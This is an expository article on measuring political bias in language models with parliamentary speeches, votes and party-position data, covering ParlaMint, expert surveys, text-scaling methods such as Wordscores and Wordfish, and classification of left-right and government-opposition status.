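# Using Parliamentary Speeches and Votes to Measure Political Bias in Language Models

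## What parliamentary records contain and how they become a test

Political bias in a language model is a systematic tendency to favour some political views, parties or groups over others. Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict and produce language. People now use them to summarise news, compare policies and draft arguments. Researchers first measured this bias mainly with questionnaires written for human voters. Several groups have since turned to parliamentary records, which contain published speeches, motions and votes, each tied to a speaker or party.

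A speech in a parliamentary record is a transcript with a name and a date. A motion is a formal proposal that members vote on, for example a request that the government keep a hospital open. In a roll-call vote, the parliament records each member's choice by name. For other votes, it may record only the total or which parties were in favour. Party labels make this material useful for testing because members speak and vote as members of a party, so researchers don't have to decide whether a given sentence sounds left-wing.

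### ParlaMint as an example

ParlaMint has the broadest European coverage of any collection of parliamentary records. *ParlaMint II* (Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams across Europe converted their parliaments' transcripts into one shared format, covering 29 countries and autonomous regions and 24,134 speakers. Erjavec, Kopp and colleagues released version 5.0 in July 2025, with 8,073,406 utterances and about 1.23 billion words. Most of the national collections start around 2015 and stop in 2022, so they don't cover the last four years of politics.

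ParlaMint's coverage is uneven. The British part has almost 127 million words and includes both houses, while the Latvian part has 9 million. Austria's debates go back to 1996, but France's span less than five years. The Italian part covers only the upper house. Germany, the European Parliament and the US Congress are not included, so researchers use separate records for them. CLARIN, the European infrastructure for language data that hosts ParlaMint, lists 35 parliamentary collections, one of which contains European Parliament debates from 1996 to 2011.

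Each ParlaMint speech is labelled with the speaker's name and role, and for most members also their gender, their party and whether they served as a minister. Most of the collections also mark which parties were in the governing coalition and which were in opposition. In most of the parliaments, the chair gives around half of all speeches, largely to call the next speaker or deal with procedure. Anyone building a test has to remove these speeches because they have no political content. Votes appear only in transcribers' remarks, alongside notes of applause and interruptions, so researchers who need motions and how each party voted on them have to use the parliaments' own voting records.

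The 2025 release labelled every speech with a topic, such as health or immigration. Parties talk about different things, so if a test ignores topic, a difference in subject can look like a difference in politics. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, had GPT-4o label about 35,600 speeches and then trained a smaller model on those labels to handle the other eight million. On a Croatian sample, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Even after the team set aside speeches that the smaller model labelled with low confidence, its labels matched the human annotator's in only 69 per cent of Bosnian test cases and 76 per cent of English ones, so comparisons within a topic still mix topics to some extent.

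### Where party positions come from

To find out whether a model does worse on parties further to the right, a researcher needs each party's position as well as its name. The position is a number that places the party on a left-right scale.

Much of the European work takes that number from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which asks political scientists to rate the parties of a country they know. For the latest wave, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, collected ratings of 279 parties in 31 countries from 609 experts. The published position is the average of the experts' answers. The codebook for the previous wave, by Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues (2020), in *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey*, defines three scales that recur throughout this literature, each running from 0 to 10:

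- General left–right is a party's overall ideological stance, from extreme left (0) through the centre (5) to extreme right (10).
- Economic left–right concerns privatisation, taxes, regulation, public spending and the welfare state. Low scores go to parties that want an active government role in the economy, high scores to parties that want a smaller one.
- GAL–TAN is the social and cultural scale. Its name abbreviates green, alternative and libertarian at the low end, and traditional, authoritarian and nationalist at the high end. Parties near 0 favour wider personal freedoms, for instance on abortion, divorce and same-sex marriage; parties near 10 put order and tradition first and want the government to act as a moral authority.

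A party's positions on the economic and cultural scales often differ. Rovny and colleagues describe the Hungarian Fidesz and the Polish PiS as radical right parties that lean left on economics, and a new German party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, as far left with far-right positions on culture. If a model scores badly on speeches from such parties, a single left–right number cannot show whether the cause is economics or culture. Experts in different countries may also interpret the left–right scale differently, which is a problem for tests that compare countries.

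Election manifestos offer a source that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a party as a whole. The Manifesto Project has sorted the statements in party programmes into policy categories for over 1,000 parties in more than 50 countries, going back to 1945. A common formula then compares the number of right-wing statements, *R*, with the number of left-wing ones, *L*:

position = log((*R* + 0.5) / (*L* + 0.5))

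A manifesto with 60 right-wing and 30 left-wing statements scores about 0.68, reversing the counts gives −0.68, and equal counts give 0. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the formula working when one count is zero. The method is weak at the extremes because, if a programme is as far right as the scale goes, every coding mistake moves the party towards the middle.

Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, compared expert ratings and manifesto scores with the positions that members of parliament gave for themselves, for 131 parties in 17 EU countries. On left–right, the expert ratings were closer to the politicians' own positions than the manifesto scores, which were pulled substantially towards the centre. On European integration, neither source was clearly better. These results are a fair reason to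 prefer expert ratings for left–right positions, but not to treat them as the truth.

Researchers can also estimate politicians' positions from their votes or from texts such as speeches, using methods known as ideology scaling. Methods that use votes place members who often vote alike close together and members who rarely do far apart. Wordfish, a method for texts, estimates positions from how often speakers use each word. These positions are based on what politicians do, but coalition partners tend to vote together whatever they believe, so a scale built from votes may partly reflect who is in government.

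Linking any of these numbers to the speeches is difficult. In *Adding political orientation metadata to ParlaMint corpora*, Meden, Skubic and Erjavec could match only 237 of 576 ParlaMint parties to a CHES entry, even within the countries CHES covers. They therefore added the left–right description from each party's Wikipedia page, which by version 4.1 provided labels for 892 of 999 parties and parliamentary groups. The sources sometimes differ. Wikipedia describes the Belgian Mouvement Réformateur as "centre-right", the compiler of the Belgian data chose "centre-right to right", and the experts' overall score for the party rose from 6.35 in 2002 to 7.0 in 2010.

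### Three questions about bias, and what questionnaires can answer

Studies of political bias often treat three questions as one, though each needs a different test. The first is which way a model leans, meaning the political direction of the views it expresses or sides with. A model leans left if it mostly backs left-wing proposals when asked to choose. The second is whether the model works equally well for every party, so that it summarizes a nationalist's speech as accurately as a green politician's. The third is whether it treats opposing requests equally. If one user wants a speech for a wealth tax and another wants a speech against it, both should get an equally good draft without a lecture. Even-handedness means giving opposing political sides the same quality of help, accuracy and respect, so it covers the second and third questions.

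A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might consistently support left-wing motions and still translate conservative speeches without errors. A model that declines every political question shows no lean, but it may garble the speeches of a small regional party because its training text included few of them.

Political questionnaires measure only lean. They typically consist of some 20 to 65 hand-picked statements, and the model has to agree or disagree with each. The best-known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements and converts the answers into an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the scoring and gave the test to eight openly available models in 14 languages, drawing 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and option order for each set-up.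 On average, most models came out on the libertarian left. Their distance from the centre depended considerably on the phrasing of the instruction, the language and the answer format. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it chose an option also changed the result.

Scoring causes part of the problem. Only 18 of the statements count towards the economic coordinate, so changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other shifts a model by more than a point on average. A program that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the social axis and looks distinctly authoritarian, while one that guesses at random averages out at the exact centre and looks moderate. Debevc and colleagues reduce these effects by averaging over many versions of the test, but most published questionnaire scores come from a few runs with one wording.

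Legislative records give researchers thousands of texts about decisions that a country really faced, in its own language, instead of a questionnaire's few dozen statements. The model's answers can still depend on the wording of the prompt. A model asked to answer "for" or "against" on a motion can favour the first option, just as it does on a questionnaire, so careful researchers have to vary the prompt in both cases.

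### One speech, from transcript to score

Suppose a parliament includes a Workers' Party, which is in opposition, and an Enterprise Party, which governs. Experts place them at 2.5 and 7.5 on economic left–right. Anna Berg of the Workers' Party tells parliament: "The government promised shorter waiting lists. Now it wants to close the maternity ward in Norvik. Keep the ward open, and pay for it by dropping the tax cut for large firms." Karl Lind of the Enterprise Party replies that the ward has too few births to be safe.

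The researcher first has to prepare the two speeches. In *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) describe how they prepared speeches from ParlaMint. They removed the chairs' contributions and very short or very long speeches, and replaced party names with a placeholder, since "I speak for the Workers' Party" would reveal the answer. They took at most 20 speeches from each person. For the left–right task, they also used different speakers in the training and test material, so that a program could not succeed by learning Berg's style.

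The researcher then gives a model the speech and a task, scores the output, and repeats this for thousands of speeches from every party. Finally, the researcher compares the parties' average scores. What the comparison measures depends on the task.

| Task for the model | Score | What a gap between parties points to |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on a motion to keep the ward open | Share of votes matching each party's | Lean |
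| Say whether Berg is left or right | Share of correct answers | Unequal accuracy |
| Predict her speech word by word | Perplexity: how poorly the model predicts the text | Whose language is more familiar from training |
| Translate or summarise the speech | Closeness to a good human version | Unequal service |
| Draft one speech for the closure and one against | Quality of the two drafts | Unequal treatment of opposing requests |

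Suppose a model translates parliamentary speeches, and its translations average 84 points out of 100 for the Workers' Party and 80 for the right-wing Enterprise Party. Suppose also that Enterprise members spend much of their time on tax law, which is hard to translate, and that on health speeches alone the averages are 85 and 84. Most of the four-point gap then comes from the subject of the speeches, so the overall scores are a poor measure of political bias even though they measure translation quality correctly.

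### What would make such a test valid

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure, and the translation example shows the most common threat to it. Party is correlated with topic, being in government, speaking style and a handful of prolific speakers, and any of these can produce a gap between parties. Comparing speeches that are similar in these respects rules out some of these explanations. An experiment can go further by keeping Berg's words fixed and changing only the party cue, the party name attached to the text. Any change in the score is then due to the name. However, such an experiment detects only reactions to names, so it would miss a model that handles one party's language badly regardless of the name attached.

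The labels can also be wrong because, as Çöltekin and colleagues point out, a party's position may not match what an individual member thought at the time. Wikipedia labels add another problem, because language models commonly train on Wikipedia. If a speech mentions the town of Norvik, and Berg is its well-known representative, a model may name her party's side from memory without using anything she said.

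Besides ruling out other causes, a researcher can check a score against an independent one. In their work on party positions, Ecker and colleagues reason that every source contains errors, but that two sources with different errors are more credible when they agree. Similarly, if a language model shows a lean in its votes on motions, that lean should also appear when the prompt is reworded and in other tasks, such as the arguments the model writes when it isn't asked to vote.

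## Placing parties on a scale from their speeches in the European Parliament

CHES has no ratings for individual members or for parties the experts left out, so researchers place them with ideology scaling. Political scientists have developed several methods for scaling texts since the early 2000s. Anyone who uses the results to test a language model needs to know what the numbers measure, because a scale that looks like left–right can turn out to measure something else, as happened with speeches from the European Parliament.

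### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores, a method that uses only a text's word counts and ignores its meaning. The researcher chooses a few reference texts and gives each a position on a scale. A program then calculates a score for every word in them and uses those scores to place new texts.

Take two reference speeches, one at −1 (left) and one at +1 (right). The word "efficiency" appears 2 times per thousand words in the left-wing speech and 6 times per thousand in the right-wing one. Someone who sees only that word, and knows it comes from one of the two speeches, should put the chance that it is the right-wing one at 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. The word's score is the average of the two positions, weighted by those chances:

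score = 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = 0.5

In general, let F_wr be the frequency of word *w* in reference text *r*, and A_r the position of that text. The chance that the word comes from text *r*, and then the word's score, are:

P_wr = F_wr / Σ_r F_wr

S_w = Σ_r (P_wr × A_r)

The score of a new speech is the average score of its words, leaving out any that appear in none of the reference texts. Suppose a speech has 100 words. Four are "efficiency", which scores 0.5, and six are "ward", which scores −0.8 because the left-wing speaker used it far more often. The other ninety are words like "the" and "government", which score 0 because both speakers used them equally. The total is 2.0 − 4.8 = −2.8, so the speech scores −2.8 / 100 = −0.028.

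That result is slightly to the left. Common words pull every speech's raw score towards the middle, so Laver and colleagues stretch the new texts' scores until they are as spread out as those of the reference texts. This keeps the speeches in the same order, but makes each speech's score depend on which other speeches are in the batch.

The method can work well even when researchers cannot read the language. Laver and colleagues, who could not read German, scored words from the 1990 manifestos of four German parties. They then used those scores to place the PDS, the successor to East Germany's Communists, whose own texts had not been used in the scoring. The PDS came out on the far left of economic policy. The same word counts also worked for social policy once the researchers supplied a second set of reference positions. The Free Democrats, who were on the right of the economic scale, came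 out on the liberal side of the social one, where experts also put them.

The reference texts determine what the scale measures. For a 1991 confidence debate in the Irish parliament, Laver and colleagues set the prime minister's speech at +1 and those of two opposition leaders at −1, so the scale measured support for the government rather than ideology. The raw scores of individual speeches ran only from −0.41 to −0.25, close to the average of the three reference positions (−0.33), but ministers from the main governing party still came out as the most pro-government group. Laver and colleagues advise against using manifestos as references for speeches, because written and spoken political language differ in vocabulary. The references should also cover the whole range of the scale, and longer ones are better.

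Herzog and Mikhaylov (2018), in *Database of Parliamentary Speeches in Ireland, 1919–2013*, built a different scale with the same method. They used the social affairs minister's speeches as the pro-spending reference and the finance minister's as the anti-spending reference, then placed the rest of the cabinet between them. Across eight high-spending departments, ministers nearer the anti-spending end ran smaller budgets, with a correlation of −0.95 between a minister's position and their department's share of the budget. Across the whole cabinet, the correlation was −0.53 and just missed statistical significance. The stronger correlation could also reflect the subjects ministers have to discuss. A health minister has to talk about patients and services whatever they think of public spending, and those words may count as pro-spending simply because the reference speaker ran a welfare department.

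### Wordfish

Wordfish does away with reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts*, developed it to estimate German parties' positions from 1990 to 2005. The model treats the number of times party *i* uses word *j* as a random count from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The expected count is:

λ_ij = exp(α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i)

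- α_i adjusts for how much text party *i* has produced.
- ψ_j adjusts for how common word *j* is in general.
- θ_i is the position of party *i*, the number the researcher wants.
- β_j is how strongly the use of word *j* changes with position, and in which direction.

Suppose the word "sovereignty" has a β of 0.5 and a party at position 0 would use it 10 times. A party with the same amount of text would use it about 16 times at +1 (10 × e^0.5) and about 6 times at −1. A word with a β of 0 appears equally often at every position, so it doesn't help place a party. The program takes only the counts as input and searches for the values of all four terms that make those counts most probable, with the positions constrained to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

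The formula does not define left or right. Reversing the sign of every θ and every β leaves their product unchanged, so the mirror image fits the data equally well and the researcher has to decide which end is which. The larger problem is that the line may not represent ideology. Wordfish arranges parties along whichever single line best accounts for the differences in their vocabulary. Those differences may come from ideology, but they may also come from the subjects a party talks about, its country or the decade in which its members spoke.

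Time is the easiest of these to see. When Herzog and Mikhaylov ran Wordfish on the budget speeches of Irish finance ministers from 1922 onwards, the positions drifted with the years, and ministers from the same era landed near each other. The problems that budget speeches had to address had changed, so the drift can't be read as a long ideological shift. *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts* (2009), by the inventors of Wordfish, reports the same difficulty with whole German manifestos from 1969 to 2005, where changes in the political agenda dominated the results.

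One remedy is to compare speakers only when they are discussing the same thing. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) proposed Wordshoal, which runs Wordfish separately on each debate and combines the results into a common scale. Most members don't speak in any given debate, but enough of them speak in several to link the debates together. This removes much of the effect of topic. The common scale may still not be ideological, because speakers in debate after debate may divide mainly over whether they support the government.

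### What the scale measured in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament, who come from national parties in many countries, disagree about taxes and welfare and about how much power the European Union should have. Proksch and Slapin (2010), in *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, asked which of these disagreements Wordfish captures. They combined each national party's speeches into one document, estimated the parties' positions, and compared them with independent measures of where the parties stood. The estimates matched the parties' support for European integration more closely than their left–right positions.

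Suppose a language model translates speeches less accurately the closer a party is to one end of the Wordfish scale. This is evidence that the model translates Eurosceptic or pro-European parties less accurately, depending on the end, but it is not yet evidence of a left-right bias. Parties of the far left and the far right often both oppose deeper European integration, so they can be close together on the Wordfish scale even though they are at opposite ends of the left-right scale.

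Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics*, suspected that counting words was part of the problem. Two speakers can condemn homophobia in sentences that share almost no words, while two others can use nearly the same words to claim that migrants commit more crime or less. The team therefore built SemScale, which takes word meaning into account:

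1. Each word gets a list of 300 numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear around it. Words with similar meanings end up with similar numbers.
2. For each party, the program averages the numbers of all the words in its speeches. It gives more weight to words the party uses often and few other parties use.
3. It compares every pair of parties to see how similar their averages are.
4. The two least similar parties become the ends of the scale.
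5. All the other parties get positions in between, according to their similarity to every other party.

SemScale always gives the same result for the same speeches and word lists, whereas Wordfish results can vary slightly between runs. But the researcher still has to work out which end of the scale is which and what the ends stand for. Averaging also discards word order, so SemScale should help more with the homophobia example than with the one about migrants and crime.

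The team tested both methods on the speeches of 25 parties in each of two parliamentary terms, using the same speeches in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They compared the resulting positions with CHES ratings from 2002 and 2006. The table gives the average correlation across the five languages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Text used and CHES scale | Wordfish, 1999–2004 | SemScale, 1999–2004 | Wordfish, 2004–2009 | SemScale, 2004–2009 |
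|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole speeches, EU integration | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Nouns only, EU integration | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Whole speeches, left–right | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Identified people, places and events only, left–right | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

SemScale did better on European integration, and with whole speeches both methods were worse at left–right. Even in the best result, a correlation of 0.43, the scale accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the experts' ratings. SemScale puts 62 per cent of pairs of parties in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. With only 25 parties, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.04 to 0.7. Agreement across five languages doesn't narrow this interval much, because the texts are translations of the same speeches.

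The Wordfish figure of 0.17 is also surprisingly low, because Nanni and colleagues describe the positions Proksch and Slapin estimated earlier as highly correlated with support for integration. The two datasets differ, since Nanni and colleagues kept only speeches originally given in one of their five languages. They also ran both programs on uncleaned text, and they cite research showing that removing punctuation can shift Wordfish results. The general finding about Europe holds in both studies, but its strength seems to depend on choices that have nothing to do with politics.

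Running the programs on only certain kinds of words gave some clues about what they were measuring. When SemScale used only verbs, one end of the scale had words like "rebuild" and "redistribute" and the other had "demand" and "criticize", which the team took as a sign of a divide between parties in power and in opposition. Scales based on the names of people mentioned in speeches tracked European integration well, in some cases better than the full text, perhaps because members praise and attack each other by name. Names of organizations gave less consistent results across languages, partly because the software often confused them with places. The bottom row of the table comes from a program that matches each name to an encyclopaedia entry. This raised the left–right figures for Wordfish, but the program made some errors, such as matching the EU's Leonardo da Vinci training programme to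 the entry for the painter.

None of these scales measures left–right position in the European Parliament well enough to use, so a researcher is better off using the CHES ratings directly. It is harder to judge from the older literature whether the methods work better elsewhere. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro (2020) reviewed 61 studies in *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* and found only two that compared results from more than one parliament.

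### Asking a language model where a text stands

With a language model, a researcher can avoid the labelling problem by naming the scale in the instruction. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave a model one tweet or one sentence at a time and asked where the text stood between 0 (extremely left) and 100 (extremely right). The model could answer "NA" if the text had no political content. To place a longer text, they averaged the scores of its sentences.

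In Anna Berg's speech about the maternity ward, for example, a model might answer NA for the sentence about waiting lists, 40 for the one about the planned closure, and 16 for her demand to drop the tax cut for large firms. The speech as a whole would then score 28.

Le Mens and Gallego tried this with the leading models of May 2024 on four kinds of text, each with its own benchmark:

- 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, which 597 people recruited online had also rated.
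- 98 US senators, placed by averaging 100 tweets each and compared with a scale built from their roll-call votes.
- 18 British party manifestos, which political scientists had coded sentence by sentence.
- 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on state subsidies, given in ten languages.

The best models' positions correlated above 0.90 with the benchmarks. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost $1.50, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

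For the European Parliament speeches, the model placed each sentence, in its original language, on a scale from "anti-subsidy" to "pro-subsidy", using English instructions that explained the debate. The benchmark was the average rating from people who had read official translations in six languages. GPT-4o did best, and its scores also separated stronger from weaker supporters among speakers who had voted the same way. Its result is much better than a correlation of 0.43, but the task was also much easier to define. The prompt specified the scale and every speech was about the same question, whereas Wordfish and SemScale had to find a scale in five years of speeches about everything from railways to stem cells.

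A high overall correlation can also make a method look more accurate than it is when two parties are far apart. In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a list of US senators' names and asked it to place each one on a left–right scale. They repeated this with the names in different orders and averaged the answers. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with a standard scale built from roll-call votes, but the correlations within the two parties were 0.83 and 0.72. Much of the 0.97 came from telling Democrats from Republicans, which is easy when the model has the senator's name.

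Scores for names mostly reflect what a model has learned about politicians' reputations, so O'Hagan and Schein also had the same model score 250 tweets by each senator. The model first decided whether a tweet was ideological, then explained its reasoning and gave a number. Senators' average tweet scores correlated at 0.94 with the scores the model had given their names. Among Republicans, the two sets of scores matched only when the prompt made the model explain its reasoning before scoring.

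### The circularity objection

A language model that places speeches on a left-right scale may itself lean left or right. This is a problem if researchers then use the scale to test whether language models lean left. If the model that sets the scale treats mildly left-wing views as the centre, a left-leaning model will look neutral. O'Hagan and Schein include political slant in their list of reasons to distrust using language models to set such scales.

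*L(u)PIN* (Kato, Purnomo and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in letting a model define the scale. It placed members of Japan's lower house on two issues, one of which was whether to restart nuclear power plants. GPT-4 wrote five speeches for each side, and a second program turned these speeches into lists of numbers, much as SemScale does with words. The line between the two sides' averages became the scale, and the researchers placed each politician along it. A politician's position on nuclear power therefore depends on how much they sound like the speeches GPT-4 wrote for each side. If GPT-4 writes a thoughtful speech for one side and a caricature for the other, the scale will be skewed.

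A high correlation with human ratings does not rule this out. Suppose people place four speeches at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model places the same speeches at 35, 50, 65 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the gaps are proportional, but the model places the second speech at the midpoint of the scale, while people place it left of centre. The correlations that Le Mens and Gallego report are therefore good evidence that a model can rank texts, but weak evidence that its midpoint matches the one people use.

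A shifted midpoint does little damage when a researcher wants to find out whether a model translates right-wing speeches worse than left-wing ones, because that mainly requires having the speeches in the right order. It matters more for a claim that a model leans left, which requires knowing where the middle is.

Every scale, whether or not a model made it, takes its reference point from somewhere. Laver and colleagues compare the problem to two people facing each other, who will disagree about what is on the left until they pick something outside themselves to go by. Expert surveys depend on experts, and Wordscores depends on whoever chose the reference speeches. But the reference point should also be unlikely to share the errors of the thing being tested. Language models learn from much of the same text, so one model is a poor check on another, and agreement between several of them is weaker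 evidence than it appears.

Human ratings are a better check because they come from outside the models, but they have weaknesses. The people who rated tweets for Le Mens and Gallego received no definition of left or right, and they agreed less about tweets from a single party than about the whole set. Researchers also have to compare the ratings with the model's scores point by point, because a correlation wouldn't reveal that the model is, say, ten points to the right of the raters on average. Once they know about such a gap, they can correct for it. Votes don't depend on how anyone reads a text, so they are good for checking the order of politicians, but they don't show where neutral is either.

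Another reply is to hide who is speaking. Le Mens and Gallego's prompt described the author of a tweet only as a member of Congress, without a name or party. They also chose tweets published after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. But the training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which they also used, ran two years later, so those models may have been trained on the tweets. Even without a name, a text can identify its author, as the mention of Norvik would identify Anna Berg.

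O'Hagan and Schein invented their texts, so no model could have memorized them. In one test, a student mentions a new community garden at dinner, and a parent complains about it in one of 24 ways. GPT-4 placed the parents' politics much as the two researchers would have, but the benchmark was just their own opinion.

Hiding names and inventing texts both address what a model has memorised, but not what it treats as moderate. A model that treats a small tax cut as radical will score it that way whether or not it can identify who proposed it. Newer models are far more capable than those of 2024 and should misread fewer speeches, but reading a speech correctly doesn't determine where the political centre is.

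Kato and colleagues used outside information to check their scale in two ways. They built a second version from the speeches of two real politicians with known opposing views, and they compared their results with party positions from Mielka, a Japanese non-profit organization that analyses manifestos. Their results were similar to Mielka's. This supports the party estimates, but the study covered only six parties. The method was meant to place individual members, and party-level estimates can't confirm that it does so correctly.

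For now, it is safest to use language models to sort individual speeches and to take the standard for judging models from elsewhere. If a model has to do the scaling, human raters should score a sample from across the range, including texts near the middle. Tests that ask models to vote on real motions can avoid much of the problem, because the parties' votes come from the parliament's record and the scale comes from CHES.

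## Telling left from right and government from opposition

When Anna Berg attacks the closure of the maternity ward, she speaks both as a left-wing politician and as a member of the opposition. The government–opposition divide is the difference in speech and voting between parties in government and parties outside it, whatever their ideology. If a language model does worse on the Workers' Party's speeches than on the Enterprise Party's, a researcher who compares only party averages can't tell whether the cause is left-wing views or the language of opposition.

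### Two classification tasks from 29 parliaments

Çöltekin and colleagues built their ParlaMint dataset for two tasks. From a single speech, a program classifies the speaker's party as left or right in one task, and as government or opposition in the other. The dataset covers 29 national and regional parliaments, with 28 in the left–right task and 25 in the government task. Some countries appear only in the left–right task because they have no formal division between coalition and opposition.

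The left–right labels come from Wikipedia. Everything from "far-left" to "centre to centre-left" counts as left, so a communist and a mild social democrat get the same label. Everything from "centre to centre-right" to "far-right" counts as right. Parties in the exact centre are excluded, as are parties that don't fit on the scale.

The left–right task uses different speakers for training and testing, so that a program can't succeed by recognising people. In the government task, the same person should ideally appear in government in one set and in opposition in the other, so that recognising her leads to the wrong answer. The records allowed this only in Austria, Slovenia and Ukraine. In Galicia, Hungary and Poland, no speaker changed roles.

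Çöltekin and colleagues then ran a deliberately simple baseline program, which learns which short strings of letters are more common on each side. They scored it with the F1 measure, which they calculated for each side separately and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the right, precision is the share of speeches labelled "right" that come from right-wing parties, and recall is the share of right-wing speeches that the program labels correctly. About 83 per cent of speeches in the Polish test set come from the right, so a program that labels every speech "right" is correct that often. But its F1 is 0.91 for the right and 0 for the left, which gives an average of 45.4 out of 100. Random guessing scores about 50 when the two sides are equally common.

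| Parliament | Left or right | Government or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Sweden | 75.5 | not in task |
| Greece | 75.2 | 64.0 |
| United Kingdom | 74.9 | 70.9 |
| Spain | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| Ukraine | 58.9 | 45.4 |
| Hungary | 55.8 | 84.9 |
| Austria | 51.9 | 65.0 |
| Italy | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| Poland | 45.4 | 75.6 |
| France | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| Latvia | 44.6 | 52.3 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 41.6 | 45.9 |
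| Slovenia | 40.7 | 53.7 |

The baseline averages about 57 for left–right and 63 for government status across the parliaments in each task. The left–right scores for Poland, Latvia and Bosnia are exactly what a program would get by answering "right" every time. This doesn't mean left and right sound alike there, because the program had little to learn from. Only 11 per cent of the Polish training speeches, for example, came from the left. Parliaments with more training speeches generally scored higher. Turkey's high scores are harder to explain this way. Çöltekin and colleagues suggest that political polarisation may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

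The high government scores for Hungary and Poland are also weaker evidence than they look, because no speaker there switched between government and opposition. A program could score well by recognising the governing party's favourite subjects without learning how governments talk. Of the three countries where the test guards against this, only Austria scores well above 50.

Later systems did better. Palmqvist, Jiremalm and Picazo-Sanchez (2024), in *Policy Parsing Panthers at Touché*, trained language models to predict both labels together. Their entry won the first competition on this dataset, averaging 79 for left–right and 83 for government status. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes the next competition, in which the organisers kept speakers in the training and test data separate for both tasks. The best averages were 66 and 70, compared with 57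 and 63 for the baseline. Different teams took part, so the stricter split may not have caused the lower scores.

The winning left–right entry of 2025 used a language model to turn English translations into lists of numbers, but it scored less than a point higher than an entry that relied on short word sequences. The winning entry scored 83 on British speeches alone. The language models in that competition had at most about seven billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the much larger models of 2026 would do. A new task asked programs to place parties on four levels from strongly pluralist to strongly populist. It proved harder, and the best average score was 51.

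### When parties swap places

*Text to ideology or text to party status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2014) directly checks what such programs learn, using Canadian parliamentary speeches from 1997 to 2000, when the Liberals governed and conservative parties were in opposition. A word-counting program trained on these speeches distinguished Liberals from conservatives with 97 per cent accuracy in the English text of question period, compared with 66 per cent for always answering "Liberal".

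They then tested the program on speeches from 2006 to 2008, when the Conservatives governed. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent, below the 56 per cent they would have got by always guessing the larger group. When they trained the program on the later parliament and tested it on the earlier one, accuracy was just 35 per cent. Outdated vocabulary alone should have pushed accuracy towards chance, but the program often mistook each party for the other.

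The words that best distinguished the two sides switched from one to the other when the government changed. "Prime", mostly from "prime minister", marked conservatives when they were in opposition and Liberals when the Liberals were. "We" and positive emotional language marked whichever party governed. When Hirst and colleagues grouped the left-wing opposition parties with the conservatives for the earlier parliament, accuracy hardly changed, although the group no longer made ideological sense.

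In German parliamentary speeches, whom a speaker means by "we" tends to depend on whether the speaker's party is in government. Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Bernauer (2022), in *Who is we?*, worked out whom the word referred to in 36 Bundestag speeches. Speakers from the two governing parties accounted for 166 of the 167 uses that meant the government, while opposition speakers accounted for 94 of the 103 that meant the speaker's own party. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the Canadian results. A program that only counts words would associate "we" with a particular party, but that association can shift to a rival party after an election.

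The European Parliament has no government and opposition in the national sense. Hirst and colleagues' program separated left from right there with 79 per cent accuracy when given about 6,700 words at a time and 62 per cent when given about 270, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Words such as "unions" and "equality" marked the left, and "competitiveness" marked the right. Unlike Wordfish, which estimates a scale without labels, the program learned from left–right labels. The team also left the names of the political groups in the text, so some of the program's accuracy comes from speakers naming their own group.

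### What coalitions did to speech in Austria

Austria's records make it possible to follow parties through several changes of government. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, used 88,219 speeches from the Austrian National Council between 1996 and 2018. Nine parties sat in parliament at some point in those years. The method has four steps:

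1. Cut long speeches into pieces of 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. Train BERT, a fairly small language model, to give each piece a probability of belonging to each party.
3. Divide the members into five groups, train on four and predict the fifth, so that no prediction comes from a model trained on that member's speeches.
4. Average the probabilities over each speech, and then over each member.

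On single speeches of more than 30 tokens, F1 was around 0.6 for the four largest parties and at most 0.44 for the rest. One speech on one subject often contains few clues to the speaker's party. After averaging across each member's speeches and excluding the 10 per cent of members with the fewest speeches, the method identified the right party for 88.6 per cent of members. Sulollari and colleagues don't report masking party names, so some of this accuracy may come from members naming their own party.

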